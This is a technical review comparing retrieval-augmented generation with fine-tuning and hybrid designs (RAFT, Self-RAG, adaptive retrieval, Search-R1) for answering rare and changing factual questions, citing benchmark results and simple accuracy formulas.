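Having the model read all the retrieved passages together needs no extra training. If two of them are versions of a returns policy, the model can notice that one has a later date. However, the passages no longer have explicit weights, so a developer can't see how much each one counted.

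The original RAG system's results were already good evidence for answering from retrieved text rather than from model weights. It correctly answered 44.5% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark, compared with 36.6% for the best version of T5, although T5 had 11 billion weights and the model that wrote RAG's answers had 400 million.

### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy depends on how often its training text covers a fact. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

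The count of relevant documents is crude, since only a third of a sample of 300 contained enough information to answer the question. Rare questions might also be harder for other reasons, but people who could see the relevant text did best on the rarest ones. For a more direct test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which is good evidence that the documents themselves improve accuracy.

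Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, and accuracy rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of weights. Kandpal and colleagues extended that trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights, nearly six million times as many as BLOOM, to match people on the rare questions in Natural Questions. Their introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵, as an example, and the estimate varied with the model family and the test. The extrapolation is too long to take literally, but it made retrieval look like the only practical way to answer such questions.

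Models answered questions about both common and rare facts more accurately when the prompt included three Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved with BM25, and they improved most on rare facts. When the researchers supplied the right paragraph, accuracy was higher for rare facts than for common ones. But the retriever was a little worse at finding the right paragraph for rare facts, so retrieval reduces the models' difficulty with rare facts without eliminating it.

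Models have improved a great deal since then. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking cut that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. This evidence suggests that large models have stored most of the rare facts in Wikipedia but have trouble recalling them. A retrieved passage can correct wrong answers whether the fact is missing or the model fails to recall it, but better recall might eventually fix the second problem without retrieval.

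Models are less accurate on obscure subjects. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested them on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, including questions about when little-known institutions were founded and what rarely cited computer scientists specialise in. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on the second-hardest tier. On the hardest, the best models scored about 22–28%, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. That tier is hard partly by design, since it consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed.

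Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in weights added about 16 points to the overall score. Although models of a given size have improved quickly at reasoning, newer models did not score significantly higher here than older ones of the same size. Lin and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment suggests that better training text could change this. For now, someone who wants a small, cheap model to answer questions about obscure subjects has a strong reason to add retrieval.

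Longer answers show a similar divide. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5 was the most accurate model at every level of popularity, while smaller Llama and Qwen models had roughly a twofold gap between well-known and obscure subjects. Giving the smaller models Wikipedia search results made their English answers about obscure subjects more accurate. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that larger models do better on average but still fail on rare, specialised and culturally specific facts. Training on more public text also won't teach a model what is in a shop's internal documents.

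### Facts that change

A model's weights can't contain information about an event that happened after training. To measure how this affects a model's answers, Vu and colleagues built FreshQA, a set of 600 questions of four types. The answer to a never-changing question almost never changes, a slow-changing answer changes over several years, and a fast-changing one changes within a year or less. A false-premise question makes a false assumption that the model has to point out, for example by asking in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

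People graded each response in two ways. Under relaxed grading, only the main answer had to be right. Under strict grading, every claim in the response had to be accurate and up to date. Larger models were not reliably better at fast-changing questions, which makes sense because extra weights don't make the training text any newer. Search results made a large difference to GPT-4, as these strict scores from April 2023 show:

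| Question type | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search results |
|---|---|---|
| Never-changing | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| Slow-changing | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Fast-changing | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| False premise | 33.9% | 71.0% |
| All | 28.6% | 75.6% |

Some of this gain came from GPT-4 answering more often. Without search, it declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, and neither kind of grading gives credit for declining. Declining was often the right choice for a user who would be harmed by an outdated answer, so the table understates how well GPT-4 did without search. Strict grading also makes the gain on older facts look larger. On valid questions about the world before 2022, search added 30.5 points under strict grading but only 9.9 under relaxed grading.

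The model's use of the search results also contributed a lot to accuracy. Google's own answer box or top result was right only 39.6% of the time, while GPT-4 scored 61.4% with one search result in its prompt and 77.6% with 15.

Instructing a model to check for false premises can make it more cautious but less accurate overall. When GPT-3.5 answered with search, the instruction raised its score on false-premise questions from 36.3% to 59.7% but lowered its overall score from 56.0% to 35.2%, because the model did much worse on valid questions. GPT-4's overall score fell by less than one percentage point.

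FreshQA has become easier to answer from memory. When Zhang and colleagues tested seven models without internet access on a later version, the models scored 55–74%, and 34–47% on the fast-changing questions. The questions stay the same, and many of the answers change slowly or predictably, so a recently trained model can often get them right.

Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote new questions from recent news. On 200 questions about events in November and December 2025, the same seven models scored 10–21.5% without search. Some of their correct answers were guesses, such as naming the CIA as the US agency behind a strike on a Venezuelan dock. With up to five searches, GPT-5.2 rose from 21.5% to 74.0%, and the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 84.5%. But Llama 3.1 8B scored only 11% with search, and Kimi K2 Thinking only 48%, partly because it often wrote its search commands in the wrong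 format. The questions were chosen so that memory would be of little use, so the results show how well models search when they have to, but not how often ordinary questions require it.

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on a combined set of questions from FreshQA and two harder tests. Search raised every model's score, by 2 to 31 points, and took GPT-5.4 from 48.6% to 70.1%. When the two strongest models failed, it was mostly because conflicting information misled them after they had found the right page. The reference answers in such tests also go out of date, which accounted for about three-quarters of the errors Hu and colleagues found in them.

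*How often do Answers Change?* (2026) criticises existing tests for treating information as either current or outdated, and proposes sorting questions by how often their answers change and how steady that rate is. The criticism is a little unfair to FreshQA, which does separate slow from fast changes. Still, a developer who could estimate the rate for each question could search only when the model's memory is likely to be out of date.

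### When retrieval pays

Whether retrieval raises accuracy depends on how often it finds the answer, and on how well the model would have done without it. Let r be the share of questions for which the retrieved text is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information for a definite answer. Let a be the system's accuracy on those questions and b its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then

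r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Retrieval wins if this is higher than c, the accuracy of the same model answering from its weights alone.

With the invented values r = 0.7, a = 0.85 and b = 0.35, the system's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.595 + 0.105 = 0.70. Retrieval then raises accuracy by 20 percentage points if the model would get 50% right from memory, but the same retriever lowers it by 10 if the model would get 80% right.

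As long as a is greater than b, the condition rearranges to

r > (c − b) / (a − b).

The retriever has to find sufficient text for more than 30% of questions when c = 0.5, and for more than 90% when c = 0.8. If c is above 0.85, no retriever can help this model, because it would do better from memory even if the right passage were always in the prompt.

Retrieval is more useful for rare and recent facts because models are less likely to answer questions about them correctly from their weights. Retrieval may also be a little less reliable for these facts, as Kandpal and colleagues found for rare ones, but that drop is usually much smaller. For famous, stable facts, models already do well from their weights, so retrieval adds little.

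The model's reading ability sets a, which is below 1 even for the strongest models that Hu and colleagues tested. As for b, a model with poor passages can still fall back on its memory. Lewis and colleagues' system got 11.8% of Natural Questions right when none of its passages contained the answer, whereas a system that could only copy from the passages would have scored zero. That 11.8% can't be compared directly with c, because questions that defeat the retriever are probably harder than average. To find out whether poor passages do harm, a researcher has to test the model on those same questions without any passages. If c₁ is its weights-only accuracy on the questions with sufficient text and c₀ its accuracy on the others, the net gain from retrieval is

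r × (a − c₁) − (1 − r) × (c₀ − b).

The first part is what good passages add, and the second is what poor ones take away. If c₁ and c₀ are both 0.5 in the invented example, good passages add 24.5 points and poor ones subtract 4.5, which gives the same 20-point gain.

The invented system has so far answered every question, getting 70% right and 30% wrong. At a penalty of λ = 1 per wrong answer, it scores 40 points per 100 questions. If it abstained whenever the retrieved text was insufficient, its score would rise to 49, because the answers it withheld would have been right only 35% of the time. Its accuracy over all questions would fall to 59.5%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted would rise to 85%. A model that got 80% right from memory and never abstained would still score higher, with 60 points.

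## The case for combining trained weights with retrieval

Researchers use "hybrid" for three different designs and often mix them up. In the first, the developer trains the model on the subject, and the system also retrieves passages for each question. In the second, the developer trains the model to read retrieved passages well, for instance by ignoring irrelevant ones. In the third, the system chooses for each question whether to answer from its weights or retrieve passages.

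The formula for a retrieval system's accuracy, r × a + (1 − r) × b, helps to distinguish the three designs. Training on the subject should mainly raise b, the accuracy when the retriever misses, because the model knows more without the retrieved text. Training to read should raise a, the accuracy when the retriever succeeds. A system that chooses whether to retrieve can leave both unchanged and gain by skipping retrieval on questions it would answer better from memory. A good result for one design is therefore weak evidence for the other two.

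### Training on the subject, then adding retrieval

A company usually knows in advance which documents its system will answer from. Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) argue in *RAFT* that retrieval alone misses the chance to train the model on these documents, and that fine-tuning alone leaves the model without them when it answers. Training on the subject also teaches a model the form of answer users expect.

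To test the combination, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on questions and answers from each of five datasets, without any documents. PubMed QA has yes-or-no questions about medical research, and HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The other three require working code that calls a model from a software library. The last row shows RAFT, their training method.

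| | PubMed | HotpotQA | HuggingFace | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrieval only | 58.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then retrieval | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |

On PubMed, combining fine-tuning with retrieval scored about 12 points higher than using either alone. On the other four datasets, adding retrieval lowered the fine-tuned model's score, by 26 points on TensorFlow Hub. Zhang, Patil and colleagues suspect this happened because the model had never been trained to take information from passages. In one example, the model had the right passage but answered a question about a screenwriter's name with the title of one of his films.

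The near-zero scores in the first row mostly reflect answers in the wrong form, so the table exaggerates how much knowledge fine-tuning added. Fine-tuning without documents also doesn't always harm reading. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same size of Llama 2 on 150,000 varied instructions and responses. With retrieval, the fine-tuned model correctly answered 48.7% of a set of questions about obscure subjects, compared with 38.2% for the original model. Broad training may preserve a model's reading ability better than training on one narrow type of question, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

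### RAFT, or training a model to read

RAFT stands for retrieval-augmented fine-tuning. Its training examples look like the prompts that the model will later receive from a retriever. One of them goes as follows:

1. The question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office.
2. The prompt includes the useful text, which RAFT calls the golden document. Here there are two passages, one linking the family to the Oberoi Group and another placing the group's head office in Delhi.
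3. It also includes distractors, which don't contain the answer. One describes a Ritz-Carlton hotel in Jakarta, which a careless reader could mistake for the right company. The standard recipe uses four distractors.
4. The target response quotes the relevant sentences word for word, reasons from them and ends with "Delhi". GPT-4 wrote this reasoning after seeing the question, the documents and the correct answer.
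5. In some of the examples, the developer removes the golden document but leaves the target response as it is.

The model then learns from these examples by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Because the fifth step trains the model to give answers that the prompt doesn't support, it pushes the model to memorise some of them, so RAFT also partly trains the model on the subject itself. The best share of examples to leave intact ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the dataset, so removing documents does not always help. Removing them may also make the model less likely to abstain when retrieval fails, because it has practised giving definite answers from irrelevant passages. The tests couldn't detect this effect because they measured only accuracy.

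RAFT beat fine-tuning alone by 14 points on PubMed, 29 on HotpotQA and 13 on HuggingFace, but by no more than 0.3 on the other two datasets. It beat retrieval alone by 14 to 76 points, though much of that lead comes from learning the expected form of answer. The fairest comparison is with the model that had both ordinary fine-tuning and retrieval. RAFT beat that model by 27 to 31 points on three datasets and by about 2 on the other two.

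Much of this gain came from the quoted reasoning. Without it, accuracy fell to 25.6% on HotpotQA and to 59.1% on HuggingFace, where it was slightly below fine-tuning alone. A stronger reader model may not need the training. GPT-3.5 with retrieval scored 41.5% on HotpotQA, higher than RAFT, although it did worse on the other four datasets.

### PopQA and choosing by popularity

A system that chooses between memory and retrieval needs some sign of which will do better. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested the popularity of the question's subject as that sign. Their models are long out of date, but the experiment clearly shows the benefits and drawbacks of retrieval.

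They sampled facts from Wikidata and turned each one into a question using a template for its type of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. The resulting dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions covering 16 types. They measured popularity by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Page views depend only on the subject, so a system can use them to decide how to treat a new question. It can't use Kandpal and colleagues' counts of training documents this way, because those depend on knowing the answer.

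Mallen and colleagues tested ten models with and without a single retrieved Wikipedia paragraph. GPT-3 davinci-003, the strongest, answered about 35% of the questions correctly from memory. On the 4,000 least popular subjects it got 19%, hardly better than a model with 6 billion weights. Retrieval helped most on these subjects. On popular ones, GPT-3's memory was as good or better. Over the whole set, the two methods compared as follows:

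| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and turned 10% from right to wrong, a net gain of 7 percentage points. The retrieved paragraph contained an accepted answer in 88% of the cases that retrieval corrected, but in only 14% of those it made wrong. By these figures, paragraphs containing an accepted answer raised accuracy by about 13.6 points, and those without one lowered it by about 6.6.

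The table also shows how accurate a rule for choosing between weights and retrieval has to be. Always retrieving gets 41% of questions right, and a perfect choice every time would get 51%. The choice matters only for the 27% of questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. Retrieval is the right choice for 63% of those questions (17 of the 27 percentage points), so a rule beats constant retrieval only if it chooses correctly for more than 63% of them.

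Under Mallen and colleagues' rule, adaptive retrieval, the system retrieves text when a subject's popularity, measured by page views, is below a threshold, and otherwise relies on memory. They set a threshold for each type of relationship, choosing the one that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of questions. The thresholds differ because some answers are easy to guess. For example, a person's name may reveal their nationality, even if the person is obscure.

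The best version reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike. For popular subjects, this version had the model write a background paragraph without retrieved text before answering, so the 51% ceiling doesn't apply exactly. Adaptive retrieval also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half, because it often skipped the search and the longer prompt. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights gained little, because they stored so few of the facts that retrieval was nearly always better.

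PopQA makes the choice easier than it is in practice, because each question is labeled with its subject and relationship. On a second dataset without these labels, Mallen and colleagues could use only the 82% of questions whose subject matched a single Wikidata entry. The thresholds also depend on the model. Gemini 3 Pro can recall most of the obscure Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so thresholds set for GPT-3 would make it search far too often.

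### Self-RAG and reflection tokens

Popularity is only an indirect clue to what a model knows. Asai and colleagues instead trained a model to judge for itself when to retrieve, and then to judge the passages and its own answer. They added special tokens to its vocabulary, called reflection tokens, which the model generates along with its text. There are four kinds:

| Judgement | Values |
|---|---|
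| Would retrieval help at this point? | yes, no, continue |
| Is this passage relevant? | relevant, irrelevant |
| Does the passage support what the model wrote? | fully, partly, not at all |
| Is the response useful? | 1 to 5 |

GPT-4 supplied between 4,000 and 20,000 sample judgements of each kind, and a smaller "critic" model learned to imitate them. The critic then added reflection tokens to the 150,000 training responses, along with retrieved passages where it judged they would help. The main model learned from these responses by next-token prediction, so it doesn't need the critic when answering questions.

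When the trained model answers, it first gives a probability to each value of the retrieval token. If "yes" gets more than a set share, 20% in most of the tests, the system retrieves several passages. The model writes a separate candidate sentence from each passage, and the system scores the candidates:

score = probability of the sentence + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness.

Each of the last three terms is the share of probability that the model gives to the best value of the corresponding token. A developer who wants answers to follow their sources more closely can increase the weight on support without retraining the model.

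Asai and colleagues' results for ChatGPT show why choosing when to retrieve could help. Retrieval raised its accuracy from 29.3% to 50.8% on PopQA questions about obscure subjects, but lowered it from 74.3% to 65.7% on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions. Self-RAG with 7 billion weights scored 54.9% on PopQA and 66.4% on TriviaQA. Its PopQA score was 6 points higher than that of the model with the same fine-tuning data and retrieval but no reflection tokens.

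Most of this advantage probably comes from judging passages rather than from deciding when to skip retrieval. The 20% threshold makes the system retrieve often, and accuracy on PopQA fell when Asai and colleagues made it retrieve less. Accuracy also fell sharply when they had the system always use the top passage. The system returns the highest-scoring candidate instead of abstaining, even if the best available support is weak.

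### From WebGPT to Search-R1

A model can also learn to run the search itself, deciding what to search for, when to search again and when to stop. This combines learning to read retrieved text with learning when to retrieve it.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links, scroll, find words on a page and save quotations to cite. It learned the commands by imitating people who had used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Nakano and colleagues also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model rated highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators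 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

Search also made GPT-3 much less likely to abstain. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, GPT-3 responded "I have no comment" to 49% of questions under one prompt, while WebGPT almost always answered. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, more often than GPT-3's. But it sometimes relied on bad sources, and it once answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues warn that citations make such errors look more authoritative.

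*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning instead of human demonstrations to train a model to search. The model attempts many questions, and training makes the choices that led to right answers more probable. The prompt instructs the model to reason before each step and to search whenever it lacks knowledge. Suppose the question is in which city Oasis gave their first concert. The model might reason that it needs the name of the venue, then write a search query between two markers. The program pauses the model, runs the query on a copy of Wikipedia and pastes the top three passages into the text. The passages name the venue as the Boardwalk, so the model searches for the club's location and writes "Manchester" between another pair of markers. The loop ends when the model gives an answer or reaches a maximum number of steps.

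The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. It doesn't directly reward good queries or penalize extra searches. "I don't know" scores 0, just like a wrong answer, so the model has no incentive to abstain, although later systems add rewards for abstaining.

In one version of the training, the model attempts each question several times. If two of five attempts are right, the average reward is 0.4. The right attempts are then 0.6 above average and the wrong ones 0.4 below, and training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less so. Leaving out some terms that keep each change small, training maximises

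Σ I(t) × ratio(t) × A(t) ÷ Σ I(t).

Here A(t) is how much better the attempt did than expected, and ratio(t) is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. I(t) is 1 for a token the model wrote and 0 for a token from a retrieved passage, so retrieved text adds nothing to the sum.

The model did not generate the words in the passages, so rewarding it for them would teach it nothing about searching. It would only make Wikipedia's phrasing more or less probable, depending on whether the attempt succeeded. *R-Search* (2025), a similar system, leaves out retrieved text for a similar reason, describing its effect as noise in training. In Jin and colleagues' test, leaving it out raised average accuracy from 34.3% to 43.1%. Continued pretraining trains on the text because the aim is to store it.

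Jin and colleagues trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on questions from two benchmarks and tested them on those and five others. These are the average scores, using the better version of each method:

| | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval, no further training | 13.4 | 18.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no retrieval | 17.6 | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, no retrieval | 22.9 | 27.6 |
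| One retrieval, no further training | 27.0 | 30.4 |
| Search-R1 | 33.6 | 43.1 |

The larger model gained more from learning to search. Its lead over ordinary retrieval was biggest on questions that need several facts. On Bamboogle, a set of such questions, its accuracy was 43.2%, compared with 20.8% using ordinary retrieval. On TriviaQA, the figures were 63.8% and 58.5%.

### Search agents in 2026

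*SearchGym* (2026), which trains search agents in a simulated environment, reports one of the largest improvements. On the same seven benchmarks, its model with 3 billion weights averaged 49.5%, compared with 35.7% for Search-R1 and 24.1% for plain retrieval. Scores again improved most on questions that need several facts.

Other successors reward the steps of a search as well as the final answer. *PiCA* (2026) trains a separate model to do this, using about 60,000 searches with each step labelled, and *Search-P1* (2026) rewards the path that a search takes. Their reported gains are hard to compare because each paper uses a different version of Search-R1 as its baseline. For the model with 7 billion weights, *PiCA* reports a Search-R1 score of 38.5% and *Search-P1* reports 39.6%, both below Jin and colleagues' best result.

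Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared four methods under the same conditions. Search-R1's simple reward gave the highest average in three of five settings. The 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many of these projects search lacked the evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. Adding the missing pages raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points, more than the difference between methods. Without those pages, Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once, presumably from memory or by guessing, and earned the reward for it, so training meant to teach a model to search can teach it to guess.

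They also compared the trained models' queries with those the untrained model wrote at the same points in each search. Under three of the four methods, the trained model's queries found fewer of the needed documents. Search-R1's queries did return fewer documents that it had already seen, so training may have taught it to look in new places rather than to write better queries.

These models are all small, and they still do poorly on difficult searches. In *CAFE* (2026), the best agent with 7 billion weights scored 7.7% on BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require long searches for obscure and connected facts, up from 4.4% before training.

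### Does a hybrid pay twice?

Critics object that a hybrid requires both preparing training data and maintaining an index, and that it can fail in the ways either method can. When a fact changes, updating the index still leaves the old version in the weights. A system that chooses between weights and retrieved text can also rely on its weights when it shouldn't.

This objection is strongest against training a model on the subject itself. That training has to be repeated when the facts change, and the RAFT table shows that it can make a model worse at using the documents it retrieves. The objection is weaker against training a model to read or search, because those skills don't go out of date when a document does.

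Learned search takes more model calls per question. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), retrieving once and then answering took one call and got 8–11% right on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts, while searching repeatedly took more than 70 calls and got about 21% right. Most of that effort would be wasted on questions about single facts. In *Search-P1*, more than 60% of the successful answers on Natural Questions needed only one search.

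A system that chooses how much to retrieve for each question can be cheaper than one that always retrieves, as adaptive retrieval was with GPT-3, but poor choices can make it slower and less accurate. In *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models*, Jünger, Lovelace and colleagues (2026) tested a system that estimates how complex a question is and then retrieves either once or repeatedly. On one set of questions, it got 34.1% right and took 5.4 seconds per question, whereas retrieving once for every question got 44.5% right and took 0.7 seconds. It was also less accurate on three of the other four sets.

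### Testing whether the parts add up

To find out whether a combination is worth having, a researcher needs to test four versions of one model on the same questions: with neither method, with training only, with retrieval only and with both. Without the training-only result, for instance, nobody can tell whether retrieval still helps once the model has been trained. The practical test is whether the combination beats the better of the two single methods. A stricter test is whether the gains add up, which they do if

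both − training only − retrieval only + neither

is at least zero. A negative result doesn't make the combination useless. Both methods may correct some of the same answers, and no answer can be corrected twice.

For ordinary fine-tuning in the RAFT table, the sum is +9.6 on PubMed and −69.3 on TensorFlow Hub. The TensorFlow Hub result is a real failure because the combination also did worse than fine-tuning alone. Similar comparisons in agriculture and medicine have had mixed results.

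Jin and colleagues' table has nearly all four scores needed to make this comparison for reinforcement learning. For the model with 7 billion weights, the sum is 43.1 − 27.6 − 30.4 + 18.1 = +3.2, so the combined gain is slightly larger than the two separate gains added together. But Search-R1 could search several times, while the retrieval-only model searched once. The sum is positive on all four benchmarks that need several facts, and it is −3.2 on Natural Questions, −7.8 on TriviaQA and +0.3 on PopQA, where one search is usually enough. The surplus may therefore come from the extra searches. Training a model in the same way but allowing it only one search would test this.

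The comparison should also count wrong answers and abstentions separately for each of the four versions, since a hybrid could gain accuracy simply by guessing more often.

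## Which approach is more accurate in controlled comparisons

Most studies that tested further training and retrieval on the same questions found retrieval more accurate. Two studies from 2026 found further training more accurate, one with questions about recent news and the other with a medical exam. The results differ mostly because the teams trained on different material, retrieved different text and had their models answer in different ways.

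### Comparisons from 2023 and 2024

Ovadia and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Orca 2 7B, three open models with about 7 billion weights each. To get facts that the models could not have learned, they collected Wikipedia articles about events in the United States from August to November 2023. GPT-4 wrote 910 four-option questions from passages in these articles. The researchers then ran continued pretraining on the articles, with or without ten paraphrases of each passage. These are the percentages of right answers:

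| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Training on the articles | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Training with paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Training with paraphrases, and retrieval | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

Retrieval was much more accurate, but the conditions were nearly ideal for it because every question came from a passage in the collection being searched. Training on the articles alone helped two models slightly and left Llama 2 below the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases in all three models, so more varied text, such as EntiGraph later supplied, might have helped further.

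The same team also used exam questions in anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory, subjects they chose because the questions depend more on recall than on reasoning. Much of this material was probably in the models' pretraining data. Averaged over 30 combinations of model, subject and prompt, retrieval added 6.1 points, continued pretraining added 1.5, and the two together added 5.4. Ovadia and colleagues describe retrieval as consistently better than continued pretraining, although Llama 2 did slightly better with continued pretraining in two of the 30 cases. The retrieval scores are also somewhat inflated because they come from whichever number of passages, from one to five, worked best on each test, and no single number worked best throughout.

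*Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2024) compared the methods on PopQA and two similar question sets, all of which include many obscure subjects. The 12 models tested had between 80 million and 11 billion weights and answered in free text. For fine-tuning, another language model wrote questions and answers from the opening summary of each subject's Wikipedia page. For retrieval, the researchers first used an "ideal" retriever that always returned that summary, so both methods drew on the same text.

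Retrieval beat fine-tuning for every model on every set. On PopQA, Mistral 7B got 21.5% right with neither method, 30.7% after fine-tuning and 80.3% with ideal retrieval. A real retriever ranked the right summary first for only 59% of the questions, which cut the score to 60.1%, still about twice the fine-tuning score.

Combining the methods helped mainly small models. The combination beat ideal retrieval alone in 20 of 21 comparisons for models with up to 3 billion parameters, but did worse in 10 of 15 for models with 7 billion or more. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, reached 82.1% on PopQA with both methods, slightly above the best result for Llama 3 8B.

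The way the researchers adjusted the weights mattered even more. In most runs, they trained a small set of added weights and kept the original ones fixed. When they instead adjusted all of StableLM2's weights on the same questions, its accuracy from memory rose from 21.8% to 25.7%, but its accuracy with retrieval fell from 82.1% to 32.5%. This training badly damaged the model's ability to use retrieved text, as ordinary fine-tuning also seems to have done in the RAFT experiments.

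Soudani and colleagues also found that retrievers did better on unpopular subjects than on popular ones, perhaps because fewer pages compete for the top rank. Kandpal and colleagues had found a slight difference in the other direction, so obscure facts are not necessarily harder to retrieve.

### Farming advice and the case for adding up

The best-known evidence for combining the methods comes from *RAG vs Fine-tuning* by Balaguer, Benara and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-4 on questions from 573 documents (about 2 million tokens) on agriculture in Washington State. A smaller model had written the training answers with the help of retrieval, so the fine-tuned model was learning partly from a retrieval system's output.

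The test had 273 questions with free-text answers. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a guideline listing what a good answer should contain, then scored each answer against it from 0 to 1. GPT-4 also judged separately whether each answer was fully correct.

| GPT-4's score (%) | Neither | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the guideline | 75 | 81 | 80 | 86 |
| Fully correct | 36 | 45 | 60 | 61 |

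Measured against the guideline, the gains from fine-tuning and retrieval add up exactly (86 − 81 − 80 + 75 = 0). By the stricter measure, the combined gain is 8 percentage points less than the sum of the separate gains (61 − 45 − 60 + 36 = −8), and fine-tuning adds only one point to retrieval, or about three questions. For example, one question was why dust from heavily tilled fields is a concern, and the reference answer is soil loss and air quality. An answer that mentions only soil loss can earn partial credit against a guideline but is not fully correct. The second row is therefore more relevant to people who need complete answers.

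The retriever returned three passages per question, and these included the source passage 81.5% of the time. That rate fell to 75.0% when the researchers enlarged the collection to 3,888 documents, so results from a small collection may not carry over to a large one.

Fine-tuning helped Llama 2 13B less. The fine-tuned model scored 68% against the guideline, compared with 76% for Meta's general chat version. A fine-tuned Llama 2 named a rattlesnake when asked for the only spider in the Pacific Northwest known to be venomous to humans.

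### Car manuals and quality reports

Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, ran all four versions on two BMW collections, one of user manuals and one of internal vehicle fault reports. The fault reports are full of abbreviations and part numbers that models are unlikely to have seen. GPT-4o wrote questions and short answers from each manual section or fault report. The researchers used some of these for training and others for testing (13,936 and 1,417 for the manuals). The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o judged whether they were right.

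Retrieval was clearly more accurate than fine-tuning on both collections. On the manuals, fine-tuning cut GPT-4o's average answer from 166 tokens to 26, so the model had evidently learned the expected style, but its accuracy showed no statistically detectable change. Fine-tuning helped a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, more, making it about as accurate on the manuals as GPT-4o without any adaptation.

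Fine-tuning often added little once a model had retrieval. It made no detectable difference to either Llama model on the manuals, or to GPT-4o on the fault reports. A small difference could have gone undetected, but the test sets are large enough to make a big gain unlikely.

### Fine-tuning wins on news from 2024

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. Multi-hop questions require combining several facts. The team wrote more than 10,000 four-option questions from Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024, which happened after their three models were trained. They tested each model with continued pretraining on the articles, supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, and retrieval.

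| Accuracy (%) | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27.6 | 27.8 | 32.6 |
| Continued pretraining | 32.0 | 32.9 | 39.2 |
| Retrieval | 65.4 | 67.2 | 75.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3 | 83.2 | 88.4 |

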